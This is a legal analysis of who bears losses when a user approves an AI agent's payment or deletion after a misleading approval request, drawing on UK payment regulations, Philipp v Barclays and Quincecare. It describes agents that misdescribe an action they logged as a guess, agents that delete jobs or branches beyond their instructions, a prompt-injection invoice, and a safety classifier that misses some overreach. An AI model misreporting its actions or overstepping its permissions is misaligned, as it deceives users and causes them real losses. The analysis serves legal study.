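# Who Bears the Loss When a Deceived Person Approves an AI Agent's Harmful Action

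## Approving a payment and approving an AI agent's action

When a person approves an action because they misunderstand it, and the action costs money, somebody has to bear the loss. Banks and their customers have argued for years about who should, mostly in cases where fraudsters persuaded people to send them money. The same dispute now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as paying, sending or deleting on a user's behalf, often after asking the user's permission.

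Suppose a user asks an AI agent to pay a £4,000 invoice. The agent reads the invoice, prepares the payment and asks for approval to "pay the usual supplier". The user approves, and the £4,000 goes to an account that a fraudster controls. The real supplier remains unpaid.

It is hard to say whether the user agreed to this payment. They saw a request and approved it, so in one sense they did. But they agreed to pay the supplier, and the supplier got nothing. UK payment law has a default rule, written with people and banks in mind, about which sense counts.

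### Authorised and unauthorised payments

In a push payment, the payer tells their own bank to send money to another account, as with an ordinary bank transfer. In a pull payment, the payee's side draws the money out of the payer's account, as with a card purchase or a direct debit. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) uses these terms to distinguish two kinds of fraud. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the fraudster tricks the victim into instructing a payment to an account the fraudster controls. In pull payment fraud, a criminal takes money from the account or charges the card without the victim's authority. Push payments can also be unauthorised, as when a thief uses a stolen banking password to send money from an account without the owner's knowledge, and most card purchases are pull payments that the cardholder authorised.

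Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), refunds depend on whether the payment was authorised. Regulation 67 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to its execution, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give this consent in the form, and by the procedure, agreed with their payment firm (a bank or other payment service provider). They can consent before the payment or, if they and the firm have agreed on that, after it. They can also give consent through a payment initiation service provider, a company that sends payment orders to a customer's bank on the customer's behalf.

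If the customer did not consent to a payment, it is unauthorised and regulation 76 requires the payment firm to refund it, normally by the end of the business day after the firm learns of it. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. Regulation 77 lets the firm make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss in some cases where the card or other payment instrument was lost, stolen or misappropriated. The customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence failed in their duties to look after the instrument and its security details. Gross negligence means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake.

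Regulation 75 also helps the customer by placing the burden of proof on the firm. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the firm must prove that the payment was properly authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the customer's payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

A customer who authorised the payment has almost none of this protection. Regulation 79 makes an exception for pull payments, where a customer who let a payee take an unspecified amount can reclaim the money if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. The UK Supreme Court leaves out this exception when it writes that the regulations provide no reimbursement for payments the payer has authorised, but its summary is right for the typical scam transfer.

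A great deal therefore depends on consent, but regulation 67 requires only that the payer consent to the execution of the payment. The payer need not understand what the payment is for or who will really receive it, so the victim in *Philipp*, whom criminals had tricked into sending £700,000 abroad, had authorised her payments. Since 7 October 2024, a separate UK rule, the reimbursement requirement, has made payment firms repay most victims of APP scams, but it keeps the distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments.

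### What an AI agent asks its user to approve

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by four UK regulators working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines AI agents as increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly affect the real world. Under this definition, a system that reads an invoice, looks up the supplier, fills in the payment and sends it is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the invoice is not. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, from a "tool" that does only what the user asks in the moment to an "autonomous actor" that manages resources with little human help. The invoice agent belongs somewhere around the second level, an "assistant" that proposes the next step and leaves the user to carry it out, and the third, an "operator" that handles a limited job from start to finish once the user has authorised it.

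Lawyers used the word "agent" long before it was applied to AI. In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is software, and it is debatable whether the law on principals and agents is useful here.

An approval request is a message in which an AI agent or a payment firm asks a person to allow a specific action. When an AI agent sends one depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code, a programming agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists several settings for apps connected to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can ask before reading or changing anything, ask only before making changes, or approve low-risk actions automatically. The version of ChatGPT that operates websites asks the user to confirm high-impact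 actions and has a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI adds that these safeguards do not eliminate all risks.

A request for approval involves a description of the action in ordinary words and, separately, the exact command or payment order that a computer will carry out. A programmer may well read both, but somebody paying an invoice is likely to rely on the description, which the agent itself may have written. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can stand in for the human approver, receives the user's messages and the bare commands but none of the agent's prose, because a persuasive but wrong explanation might sway it. Human approvers have no such protection, and they also get a lot of requests. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of them, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close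 attention. The 93% is not by itself evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Payments can involve a second approval, through the payment firm. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The payment firm generally checks at least two independent elements from what the customer knows, has and is (a fingerprint, for example). If the bank's app also displays the payee's name, the user has a chance to catch what the agent's request left out. But authentication need not happen at every payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes arrangements in which the user authenticates once, when setting up the agent, which then decides what to buy and triggers the payment. Under such an arrangement, the user might only ever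 see "pay the usual supplier".

### Four cases

A misleading request gives the approver a false or materially incomplete picture of the action, whether or not anyone intended it to. "Pay the usual supplier" was such a request. The user's attempt to settle a bill involves an order to the agent, the agent's record of what it has read and done, the approval request, and the £4,000 payment. The falsehood can enter at different points in this process.

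1. A fraudster deceives the user directly, and the agent only carries out the order. Someone phones the user, poses as the supplier and dictates "new" bank details, which the user passes on to the agent. The approval request repeats what the user already believes.

2. A fraudster deceives the agent, which repeats the falsehood in good faith. The fraudster emails an invoice with a changed account number and the agent takes the number for the supplier's. Good faith here means only that the request agrees with the agent's record. The record itself is wrong.

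3. The agent's request contradicts its own record, and there is no outside fraudster. The agent finds no stored account for the supplier, picks the payee with the most similar name, logs that it has done so, and still asks to "pay the usual supplier". The ending of the example changes a little in this case, because the money goes to a stranger who did nothing to get it.

4. The request shows one action and the agent executes another. The user sees the supplier's correct name and account number and approves exactly that. The payment order that reaches the bank has a different account number in it.

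Case 1 is the familiar APP scam with software as an intermediary. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, describes a hypothetical close to case 2. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing instructions, which a human reader would not see, to pay into a different account, and the agent follows them. Planting instructions for an AI system in material it will read is called prompt injection. The business owner never approved the individual payment, whereas the user in the £4,000 example did, on the basis of a false description.

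One of the examples that Anthropic adapted from an internal log of incidents partly parallels case 3. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the list, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. Unlike in case 3, the agent didn't ask for approval. If it had asked to "cancel your job", its own record would have shown that it was guessing.

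Case 4 has a counterpart in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*. Regulation 69 forbids a payment initiation service provider from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction the payer has notified to it. The prohibition covers an agent provider (the company that supplies the AI agent to the user) only if it is acting as a payment initiation service provider. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports a warning from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, that a business calling itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, depending on what its agents do.

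The statutory default gives clearer answers in cases 1 and 4 than in cases 2 and 3. In case 1 the user chose the account, however wrongly, and consented to the payment. In case 4 the user consented to one payment and the bank executed another. That is about the strongest argument an approver could have that a payment was unauthorised, although the bank may answer that it received the order through the agreed procedure. In cases 2 and 3 it is unclear what the consent covered. The RUSI commentary points out that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is different from a wider discretion to select recipients, and that the rules do not make clear which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent. A user who approves "pay the usual supplier" seems to grant the narrower authority, but banks work from account numbers. The UK Supreme Court notes that regulation 90 deems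 a payment correctly executed if it went to the account identified in the payment order. That protects a bank against the complaint that it sent the money to the wrong place, but it does not settle whether the customer consented to the order.

In its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* of July 2026, the government acknowledges that the regulations predate the development of AI and asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

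Proof is also a practical difficulty. In cases 1, 2 and 3 the user may have read exactly the same words on the screen, so a copy of the approval request cannot show which case occurred. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), a law firm article, argues that providers will have to be able to reconstruct the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on and the steps it took. A record of the spending alone would not be enough. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the agent buys the shirt anyway, a flawless receipt proves the purchase but does not show whether the user approved it.

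### A loss that is not a payment

The same four cases apply to actions other than payments. Suppose an agent asks for permission to "clear temporary files", the user approves, and the agent deletes the user's customer records. A caller posing as technical support could have told the user that the folder was safe to empty (case 1), or a fraudster could have planted a false label for the agent to read (case 2). The agent might have recorded in its own log that the folder held customer records (case 3). The request might have displayed one folder while the command emptied another (case 4).

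The scope of an approval is hard to judge, even for a program designed to judge it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work in a software project. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed its classifier to block such actions, but in a test on 52 real instances of agents overstepping their instructions, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for the action.

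Payment law doesn't help the owner of the deleted records, because Regulation 76 provides refunds for payments and this case involved none. There is also no fixed sum to return, since the loss could range from an afternoon spent restoring a backup to the whole business.

### Who might pay

In the invoice example, the loss could fall on any of six parties. If nothing else happens, it stays with the user, who has lost £4,000 and may still owe the supplier. The agent provider supplied the software that wrote the request. The sending firm holds the user's account and made the transfer. Albu reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and to weigh the liabilities that could follow. The receiving firm holds the account that the money went into. The merchant, here the real supplier, loses out if it has delivered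 the goods and cannot collect payment. The fraudster has the money, except in case 3, where an unintended recipient has it.

Real arrangements can involve more parties. Ashfords lists an AI provider, a financial technology company that runs the interface, a digital wallet or payment initiator, a bank, a merchant and outside data suppliers, and observes that each may try to describe itself as a limited technical intermediary. The deletion example has fewer parties because there is no payment, and so no sending or receiving firm. There is also no fraudster unless somebody planted a falsehood. That leaves the user, the agent provider and the customers whose records were deleted without their approval.

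## What the courts say about consent obtained by fraud

In case 1, a fraudster deceives the user and the AI agent only carries out the order. Under English common law, the user clearly bears the loss unless they can recover the money from the fraudster. This follows from *Philipp*, where the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays had no duty to refuse payments that criminals had tricked its customer into making. Cases 2, 3 and 4 are harder because the AI agent supplies a part of the order that the user did not choose, and the courts have different rules for orders that come from a customer's representative.

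### The payments to the UAE

In February 2018 somebody telephoned Dr Robin Philipp, who had substantial savings with the investment firm Tilney. The caller claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority and to be investigating, with the National Crime Agency, a fraud inside Tilney and HSBC. Over a series of calls, Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona came to believe they had to move their money to "safe accounts". His phone once displayed the National Crime Agency's number, and another time the mobile number of a police officer who was trying to warn the couple.

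That officer visited on 5 March and told them she believed someone was defrauding them. They did not cooperate, because the fraudster had persuaded them not to. The same day, Dr Philipp moved £950,000 from Tilney into his wife's current account at Barclays. On 10 March the couple went to a branch, where Mrs Philipp asked Barclays to send £400,000 to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. On 13 March Mrs Philipp asked Barclays to send £300,000 to another company in the Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each payment to ask whether she had requested it and wanted to proceed, and she said yes both times.

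Those calls were approval requests, and Barclays told Mrs Philipp nothing false in them. She knew the amount, the country and the payee, but she had been deceived about why she should pay.

The police returned on 15 March but again failed to convince the couple. The next day the police contacted Barclays, which froze the account. Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 on 19 March. When the branch refused, the couple called the bank's fraud department and falsely said they would lose a contract unless the money went that day. They didn't accept that they had been deceived out of £700,000, most of their life savings, until after a third police visit on 26 March.

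Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must hold back a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding its customer. The High Court dismissed the claim without a trial in 2021, and the Court of Appeal revived it in 2022. The appeal judges thought such a duty was possible in principle, but wanted a trial to decide, with evidence about banking practice, whether Barclays had owed one. Barclays had objected that banks handle too many payments, too fast, for such a duty to work. According to *Court of Appeal holds that Quincecare duty can arise in principle*, a note by the law firm RPC, this did not worry the judges. The duty would depend on what an ordinary prudent banker would have noticed at the time, and a suspicious transfer like Mrs Philipp's implied nothing about how banks should treat millions of small ones. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously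 reversed the Court of Appeal. It allowed only a smaller claim to continue, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money.

### Why her instruction was valid

Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, started from the contract between a bank and its customer. Money in a current account belongs to the bank, which owes the customer an equal sum. The bank reduces this debt by paying whomever the customer tells it to pay, acting as the customer's legal agent. Its duty to follow the customer's instructions is strict. If the instruction is clear and the account is in credit, the bank must pay promptly, whatever it thinks of the payment. It cannot take money from the account for a payment the customer has not authorised.

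Banks also owe their customers a duty of reasonable care, and Mrs Philipp relied on it. Lord Leggatt reasoned that this duty applies only when the contract or the instruction leaves the bank something to decide. In a case from the 1920s, a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque and gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked what he meant. The House of Lords did not doubt that banks have a duty to ask in such cases, but found that this bank had not breached it. Mrs Philipp's instructions were clear, so on this reasoning the bank's duty to carry them out carefully could not require it to refuse them.

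Her lawyers also argued that she had "really intended" to send her money to safe accounts, so the instruction to pay criminals was not truly hers. This argument matters most for misleading requests, because anyone who approves one could say the same. Lord Leggatt answered it with a line from an earlier case: "Fraud does not negative intention." An intention can rest on a false belief and still be real. Mrs Philipp intended Barclays to send £400,000 to that account in the UAE, even though she wouldn't have intended it if she had known who held the account.

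The fraud did not negate her consent either. In English law, a transaction induced by fraud is generally voidable, meaning it stands until the deceived person sets it aside, which they can do only against the fraudster. Mrs Philipp could therefore demand her £700,000 back from the people she had paid, though she might not recover it. Barclays had not deceived her, so she had no ground for undoing her instruction to the bank.

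Lord Leggatt did not present this as the best way to share the losses from fraud, a question he thought belonged to regulators, government and ultimately Parliament. Courts have to decide what rights the parties had when the dispute arose, while legislators can consult widely, compare costs, and set caps and exceptions as useful compromises even if no principle supports them. Parliament had approved a compulsory reimbursement scheme two weeks before the judgment. The scheme excludes international payments and so would not have covered Mrs Philipp, according to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023).

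*Philipp* therefore settles who pays when neither a statute nor the contract provides otherwise. A bank could promise its customers to stop payments that it suspects fraudsters have induced. Barclays' terms gave it the right to refuse such payments but did not require it to. It lawfully used that right to block the £250,000.

### The honesty condition on a legal agent's authority

Mrs Philipp's claim relied heavily on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, decided in 1988. Barclays had agreed to lend a company called Quincecare the money to buy four chemist's shops. The company's chairman, who had power to sign payment orders, stole the money by having the bank send it to a firm of solicitors and having them forward it to the United States. The judge held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's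 funds, but found that Barclays had no such grounds. The judge described the rule as a sensible compromise between the bank's duty to pay promptly and its duty to take care.

Lord Leggatt kept the rule but replaced the reason for it. He saw no need for a compromise, because an order from a dishonest legal agent is not the customer's order. His argument depends on the difference between actual authority, which is what the principal allowed the legal agent to do, and apparent authority, which is what the principal led others reasonably to believe was allowed.

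Actual authority comes from the agreement between the principal and the legal agent. Lord Leggatt thought that no sane person would agree to let an agent defraud them, so permission to sign cheques covers only honest acts in the principal's interests. His main example was Sir Harold Reckitt, who went abroad and left his solicitor, Lord Terrington, with power to sign cheques "without restriction". Lord Terrington used one to help buy himself a Rolls-Royce. In 1929 the House of Lords held that he had no authority to do so, and one of the judges found it implausible that anyone would trust an agent as much as the opposite reading required.

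Apparent authority protects the bank, which cannot see what the customer and the legal agent have agreed. A company that puts its chairman in charge of its account in effect tells the bank that it may act on the chairman's orders. But the bank's reliance has to be reasonable. If the circumstances would make a reasonable banker suspect dishonesty, the bank must check with the customer. If it pays without checking, it cannot rely on apparent authority either, so it has paid without any authority and cannot debit the account. The customer doesn't need to prove that a check would have exposed the fraud, unless they also want damages for further losses.

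Peter Watts, a specialist in agency law, argued for a rule more favourable to banks. He reasoned that a customer who names someone to operate an account also directly authorises the bank to follow that person's orders. The bank should therefore not be liable unless it knows of the dishonesty or deliberately ignores it. Lord Leggatt disagreed because he saw no reason to give banks more protection than anyone else who deals with a legal agent, unless the customer has expressly agreed to it.

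The result can look arbitrary. A company defrauded by its chairman may recover its money from a bank that missed the warning signs, but a person defrauded by a stranger over the telephone may not, even if the signs were just as plain. Lord Leggatt said the rule does not favour companies over individuals, because it also protects one holder of a joint account against the other. He is right, but the rule does not help people like Mrs Philipp, who instructed the bank herself.

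The Court of Appeal's *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (2026) concerned an attempt to get around this. A fraudster set up a company, RND, in the stolen name of a real person and opened accounts for it with Moorwand, an electronic money institution. A Moorwand employee remarked that one of the documents "looks fake", but there is no evidence that anyone asked for a better one. Mr and Mrs Hamblin then paid £160,000 into RND's account for a bogus investment, and most of the money was gone within ten days, some of it spent on Bitcoin and luxury watches. The Hamblins were not Moorwand's customers, so they sued it in RND's name, arguing that the fraudster had stolen from RND by emptying its account.

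The trial judge found that Moorwand had no reason to suspect theft from RND, the High Court reversed him, and the Court of Appeal restored his decision in July 2026. Irwin Mitchell's *Quincecare, APP Fraud and the Search for a Remedy* (2026) notes that the appeal depended on an assessment of the particular facts. Lord Justice Foxton, who gave the leading judgment, said that if the High Court had been entitled to decide the matter afresh, he would have seen no basis for disturbing its opposite finding. The parties had by then spent around £1 million on the dispute, according to CMS's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors*.

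His comments on the law may matter more than the result. He read *Philipp* as creating a compelling presumption that a principal has not authorised a fraud on themselves, but not a fixed rule that they never can. He confirmed that a bank that failed to ask questions when it should have cannot defend itself by showing that the answers would have been reassuring. He also suggested that if the order was in fact authorised, the customer may have no claim, however many warning signs the bank ignored.

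Other cases continue to test the rule. *High Court applies scope of duty principle to limit damages claimed* (Bushell) reports a 2025 ruling on claims by two insolvent broadcasting companies against Bank of Scotland and Lloyds. In September 2026, Barclays failed to get a £37.8 million claim dismissed before trial, according to *Trio lurade tusentals med pyramidspel* (Colliander, 2026). The claimants are the liquidators of Denaro, a Liverpool company that they say operated as a pyramid scheme.

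### What the bank knows and the customer does not

Even a customer's own clear instruction may have limits. Lord Leggatt discussed an Australian judge's example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a factory platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. Nobody would expect the carrier to obey. The Australian judge concluded that a bank should not follow an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customer would not want it carried out if they knew what the bank knows.

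The UK Supreme Court did not decide whether this is the right test, because the test would not have helped Mrs Philipp. She already knew the warning signs she relied on, which were the size of the payments, their destination and the unfamiliar payees. The case would have been different if the police had told Barclays about the fraud before the payments. 39 Essex Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud* (2023) suggests that the bank may well then have to pass on the information and ask whether the customer still wants to pay.

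This reasoning may fit AI agents better than it fit Mrs Philipp's case. In case 3, where the agent guesses the payee and records the guess, the log contains the sort of fact that would make the user withdraw the order. The argument doesn't work against the bank, which cannot see the log, but the agent provider runs the system that wrote it. A user could argue that a provider which undertakes to carry out orders must not let its software proceed on a guess the user hasn't been told about. The provider would probably reply that it "knew" nothing because no employee had read the log, whereas the carrier in the example saw the fire himself.

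The claim that survived in *Philipp* also concerns what a bank must do after it learns of the fraud. Mrs Philipp told Barclays on 27 March 2018, and Barclays first tried to recall the money on or after 31 May. Lord Leggatt thought it arguable that the bank should have asked for her instructions at once, and that she would surely have told it to try. The bank had no such duty before 27 March, because she still wanted the payments to go through. He thought the chance of recovering anything from the UAE "seems slim", but would not dismiss the claim without a trial.

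Later courts have kept this possible duty narrow. In the High Court's *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025), a school had sent £415,909.67 in 15 payments from NatWest to a fraudster's account at Santander. Only £5.39 was left by the time Santander heard of the fraud. The judge held that Santander owed the school no duty to retrieve the money. The duty suggested in *Philipp* would come from a bank's contract with its own customer and depend on that customer's instructions, but Santander's customer was the fraudster's company. If strangers could trigger such a duty, banks would have to judge accusations against their own customers very quickly. The High Court had reasoned similarly in *Larsson v Revolut* (2024) about a victim who happened to have an account with the receiving firm, and Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

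Claims against the sending bank have a better chance. In *Barclay-Ross*, a 2025 case against Starling Bank, the court recognised that a sending bank might have a duty to try to get the money back. The claimant's facts were weaker than Mrs Philipp's because, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, Starling had contacted the receiving bank in the United States and sent three recall requests to an intermediary. Freshfields says such a claim can only be for the loss of a real and substantial chance of recovery. If a prompt recall would have had a one in five chance of retrieving £4,000, the claim would be worth roughly £800. No trial has tested the duty because the claimants against Starling and Revolut discontinued or settled, according to RPC's *Payment fraud*.

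### Deceived about the act or about the reason for it

English law has long given more protection to people who do not know what they are signing. The plea of *non est factum* ("it is not my deed") lets a signer deny that a document is theirs. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), an old man with poor sight signed the back of a bill of exchange, a tradable order to pay money, because someone had told him it was a guarantee. The court held that, if he had not been careless, his signature did not bind him, even towards an innocent person who later acquired the bill.

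Lawyers, especially American ones, call this fraud in the factum, as opposed to fraud in the inducement, where the signer knows what the document is but signs because of a lie about something else. Fraud in the factum makes the document void, so the signer can use the fraud as a defence against everyone. Fraud in the inducement makes the document voidable, and an innocent third party who has relied on it is usually protected. Lord Leggatt drew much the same line between an act that someone did not really intend and one they intended because of a lie. Mrs Philipp's instructions were of the second kind.

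A person tricked into signing a document can plead *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"), but the plea rarely succeeds. The document must be radically different from what the signer thought it was, and the signer must have taken reasonable care. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow who had broken her glasses signed what she believed was a deed giving her house to her nephew. The deed transferred the house to an associate of his, who mortgaged it and kept the money. The House of Lords held that the lender could rely on the deed. It was not radically different from what the widow had intended, because she had meant to part with the house so that someone could raise money on it, and the deed allowed that.

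Case 1 is fraud in the inducement because the user knows which account will receive the £4,000 and is wrong only about who holds it. Case 4 is close to fraud in the factum because the screen shows the supplier's account but the agent sends an order to pay a different one. There may be no fraudster in Case 4, but the user has the same kind of complaint, that the order the bank received was never theirs.

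In cases 2 and 3, much depends on what the request displayed. If it showed the account number next to the words "pay the usual supplier", the user approved the actual payment for a bad reason and is in much the same position as Mrs Philipp. In *Santander*, the school said it had named the payee as "PGW Limited", while the account belonged to "PGW Consultants Limited". The mismatch didn't matter because the school had provided the sort code and account number.

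If the request showed only the words, the user never saw the account number, which is what banks act on, and can argue that they approved a different payment. *Saunders* counts against this argument, because the widow was also wrong about who would receive her property, and the judges did not think that made the transaction radically different. A user who approves a £4,000 payment knows that £4,000 will leave the account. They would also have to explain why they didn't ask for the account number.

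The user has an easier case in the deletion example. Someone who approves "clear temporary files" thinks they are deleting unneeded files, which is entirely different from destroying a firm's customer records. Also, no innocent outsider, like the building society or the bank, has relied on the approval. The dispute is between the user and the agent provider, and the user may not need *non est factum* to win it.

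### Whether an AI agent can lack authority

In *Philipp*, the customer herself gave the order. In *Moorwand*, somebody claiming to act for the customer gave it, and Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty* (2026) cites this as the reason the *Quincecare* duty was relevant. An AI agent's order could fit either description.

The argument for treating a payment that an AI agent prepares as the customer's own order is that a legal agent has to be a person, and software isn't one. The payment would then be like one the customer types into the bank's app. With no legal agent involved, the honesty condition would not apply, and the bank would have to pay.

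But this gives the bank only limited help. The UK Supreme Court stressed that Mrs Philipp had "unequivocally authorised and instructed" the payments. A user in case 4 gave no such instruction, and can say that a faulty tool sent the order. The bank would then have to argue that by connecting the tool to the account, the user led the bank to believe that the tool's orders were genuine. That is essentially an apparent authority argument, so the bank would be relying on a doctrine it had said did not apply.

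A court could also treat the agent provider, which is a company and therefore a legal person, as the user's legal agent. But the provider is probably honest. Its managers may not have known that the software would describe a stranger as the usual supplier.

If the honesty condition requires a guilty mind, it is unlikely to help the user. But Lord Leggatt derived the condition from what a principal could reasonably have agreed to, and the agent's state of mind matters only because principals have traditionally feared dishonesty. A court could likewise ask what the user allowed the software to do. Permission to pay suppliers does not obviously include permission to pay whoever has the most similar name and then misdescribe the payee. A court could read the permission this way without deciding whether software can have intentions, and this reading fits Lord Justice Foxton's description of the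 condition as a presumption about what the principal meant.

The counter-argument is that this stretches a rule about betrayal to cover mistakes. A human bookkeeper with a general power to pay bills does not usually lose that authority by carelessly paying the wrong firm. The payment still binds the employer, who can complain to the bookkeeper. If every inaccurate request removed an AI agent's authority, its users would be better protected than people who employ humans, and banks could rely on very little that an agent sent them.

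Case 3 is the hardest to classify as a mere mistake. A bookkeeper who had written "no account on file, chose closest name" and then asked to "pay the usual supplier" would be lying, or at least would not care whether the statement was true, and English law has treated that kind of indifference as fraud since *Derry v Peek* (1889). It is an open question whether a line in a log can count as the equivalent of the bookkeeper's belief. The Singapore courts considered a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had made contracts at absurd prices without human involvement. They looked to what the programmer knew, which worked because the programs did only what they had been programmed to do. That approach is less promising for a system whose developers cannot predict what it will write.

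In case 2, the agent accepted a false invoice as genuine, as an honest bookkeeper might have. But the invoice in the RUSI commentary contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them. That looks more like an employee taking orders from a thief than one the thief has fooled. A court that cared about whose purposes the agent was serving might find that the agent had no authority when it followed those instructions, even though nobody would call the software disloyal.

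Winning this argument would not be enough to recover the money from the bank. The bank could still rely on apparent authority unless something should have made it suspicious, and a £4,000 transfer to a new payee is not very suspicious. Moorwand had an apparently fake document on file and still won. It is also unclear what suspicion means when no bank employee looks at the payment. In *Quincecare* and *Philipp*, bank staff handled the orders. Moorwand's lawyers said on appeal that its computers had made the payments automatically, but there was no evidence of this, and the Court of Appeal declined to say whether the duty applies to such payments or what monitoring it might require. When an AI agent sends an order to an automated bank, there may be no person on either side who sees the payment before it is made.

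The common law may also protect a user when the payment regulations treat a payment as authorised. In *Moorwand* the High Court judge held that consent under the regulations is "purely mechanical", a matter of following the agreed procedure, and that a bank which follows it can still breach the *Quincecare* duty. The Court of Appeal heard no argument on this. If the judge was right, an AI agent's order could be authorised under the regulations but lack the customer's authority under the general law, and the bank could not then debit the account.

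### Whether approval supplies the missing authority

In the invoice example, the user approved the payment, and the agent provider and the bank will both argue that this cured any lack of authority. The bank has the better case if the user gave the approval to the bank. If its app displays the £4,000 and the real account number and the user confirms, the bank has made the check with the customer that *Quincecare* requires, and the confirmation is the customer's own instruction. *Philipp* then applies, even if the user confirmed because of the AI agent's false description. Mrs Philipp's two telephone calls hurt her case in the same way.

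An approval that the user gave only in the AI agent's window is weaker evidence for the bank, because the bank relied on an order that arrived through the agreed channel, not on the user's answer to a request it never saw. The bank has to defend that order on the basis of apparent authority, so the user's click is mainly evidence of what they had actually allowed. A click on "Pay the usual supplier" is poor evidence that they had allowed a payment to anyone else.

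Agency law generally requires a principal who ratifies an unauthorised act to know the material facts, and a legal agent who wants permission to depart from their duties to disclose those facts beforehand. On that approach, an agent provider cannot rely on an approval that its own software obtained with a false statement. *Philipp* also supports this conclusion. Barclays could rely on Mrs Philipp's consent because it had no part in deceiving her, whereas the provider's product in case 3 took part in the deception.

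The provider's best reply is that its software is not a legal agent and owes the user no such disclosure. It would add that the user could have asked for the account number but chose to rely on a summary. It would also point to its terms of service, which might make every order the user approves binding, whatever the request said, because Lord Leggatt accepted that express wording can change the default position. A consumer could challenge such a term as unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, but a small business with a £4,000 invoice to pay would not have that protection.

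## Decisions on customers who misunderstood what they approved

In the £4,000 example, the AI agent prepares the payment and the user only approves it. Card fraud often works similarly. A fraudster enters the victim's card details on a shop's website, the bank asks the victim to confirm the payment in its app, and the victim does so, believing it will stop a fraud or bring a refund. Decisions on these disputed approvals are the closest precedents in payment law for misleading requests.

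When a customer misunderstood the payment they approved, the dispute very rarely reaches a court. Braithwaite (2026), in *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law*, reports that no UK court has ruled on gross negligence under the payment regulations, and that there are few court cases on the regulations. Customers go instead to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts for consumers, very small businesses and smaller charities. It received 35,416 complaints about fraud and scams in the year to March 2025. An investigator gives a first opinion, and if either side rejects it, an ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable". The decision does not bind other ombudsmen.

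The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes these decisions under reference numbers, without the customers' names. The decisions show in detail how ombudsmen separate authorised from unauthorised payments. They can't be used to estimate how often customers get their money back, because a customer whose bank refunds everything has no reason to complain. Banks also sometimes refund money they don't owe. In *DRN-5913212*, Revolut had chosen to refund half of a customer's loss, although the ombudsman found that it owed her nothing.

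### A clear screen and a false explanation

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6279397*, from 2026, concerns Mr R, a Santander customer. A caller posing as the bank told him he needed to protect his account. He pressed some buttons in his banking app, believing they would make the app secure, but he was approving two card payments. Santander produced copies of the screens, which displayed the amount, the payee and the question "Do you want to authorise a payment of £X GBP to leave your account?" To go ahead, Mr R had to select "Authorise the payment".

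The ombudsman, Stephanie Mitchell, accepted that Mr R probably hadn't entered his card details on the merchant's site and hadn't intended to pay anyone. She still found that Santander could treat the payments as authorised. She wrote that consent under the regulations is "a formal concept", which depends on whether the customer completed the agreed steps, not on why they did so. The UK's reimbursement requirement did not help Mr R because it does not cover card payments.

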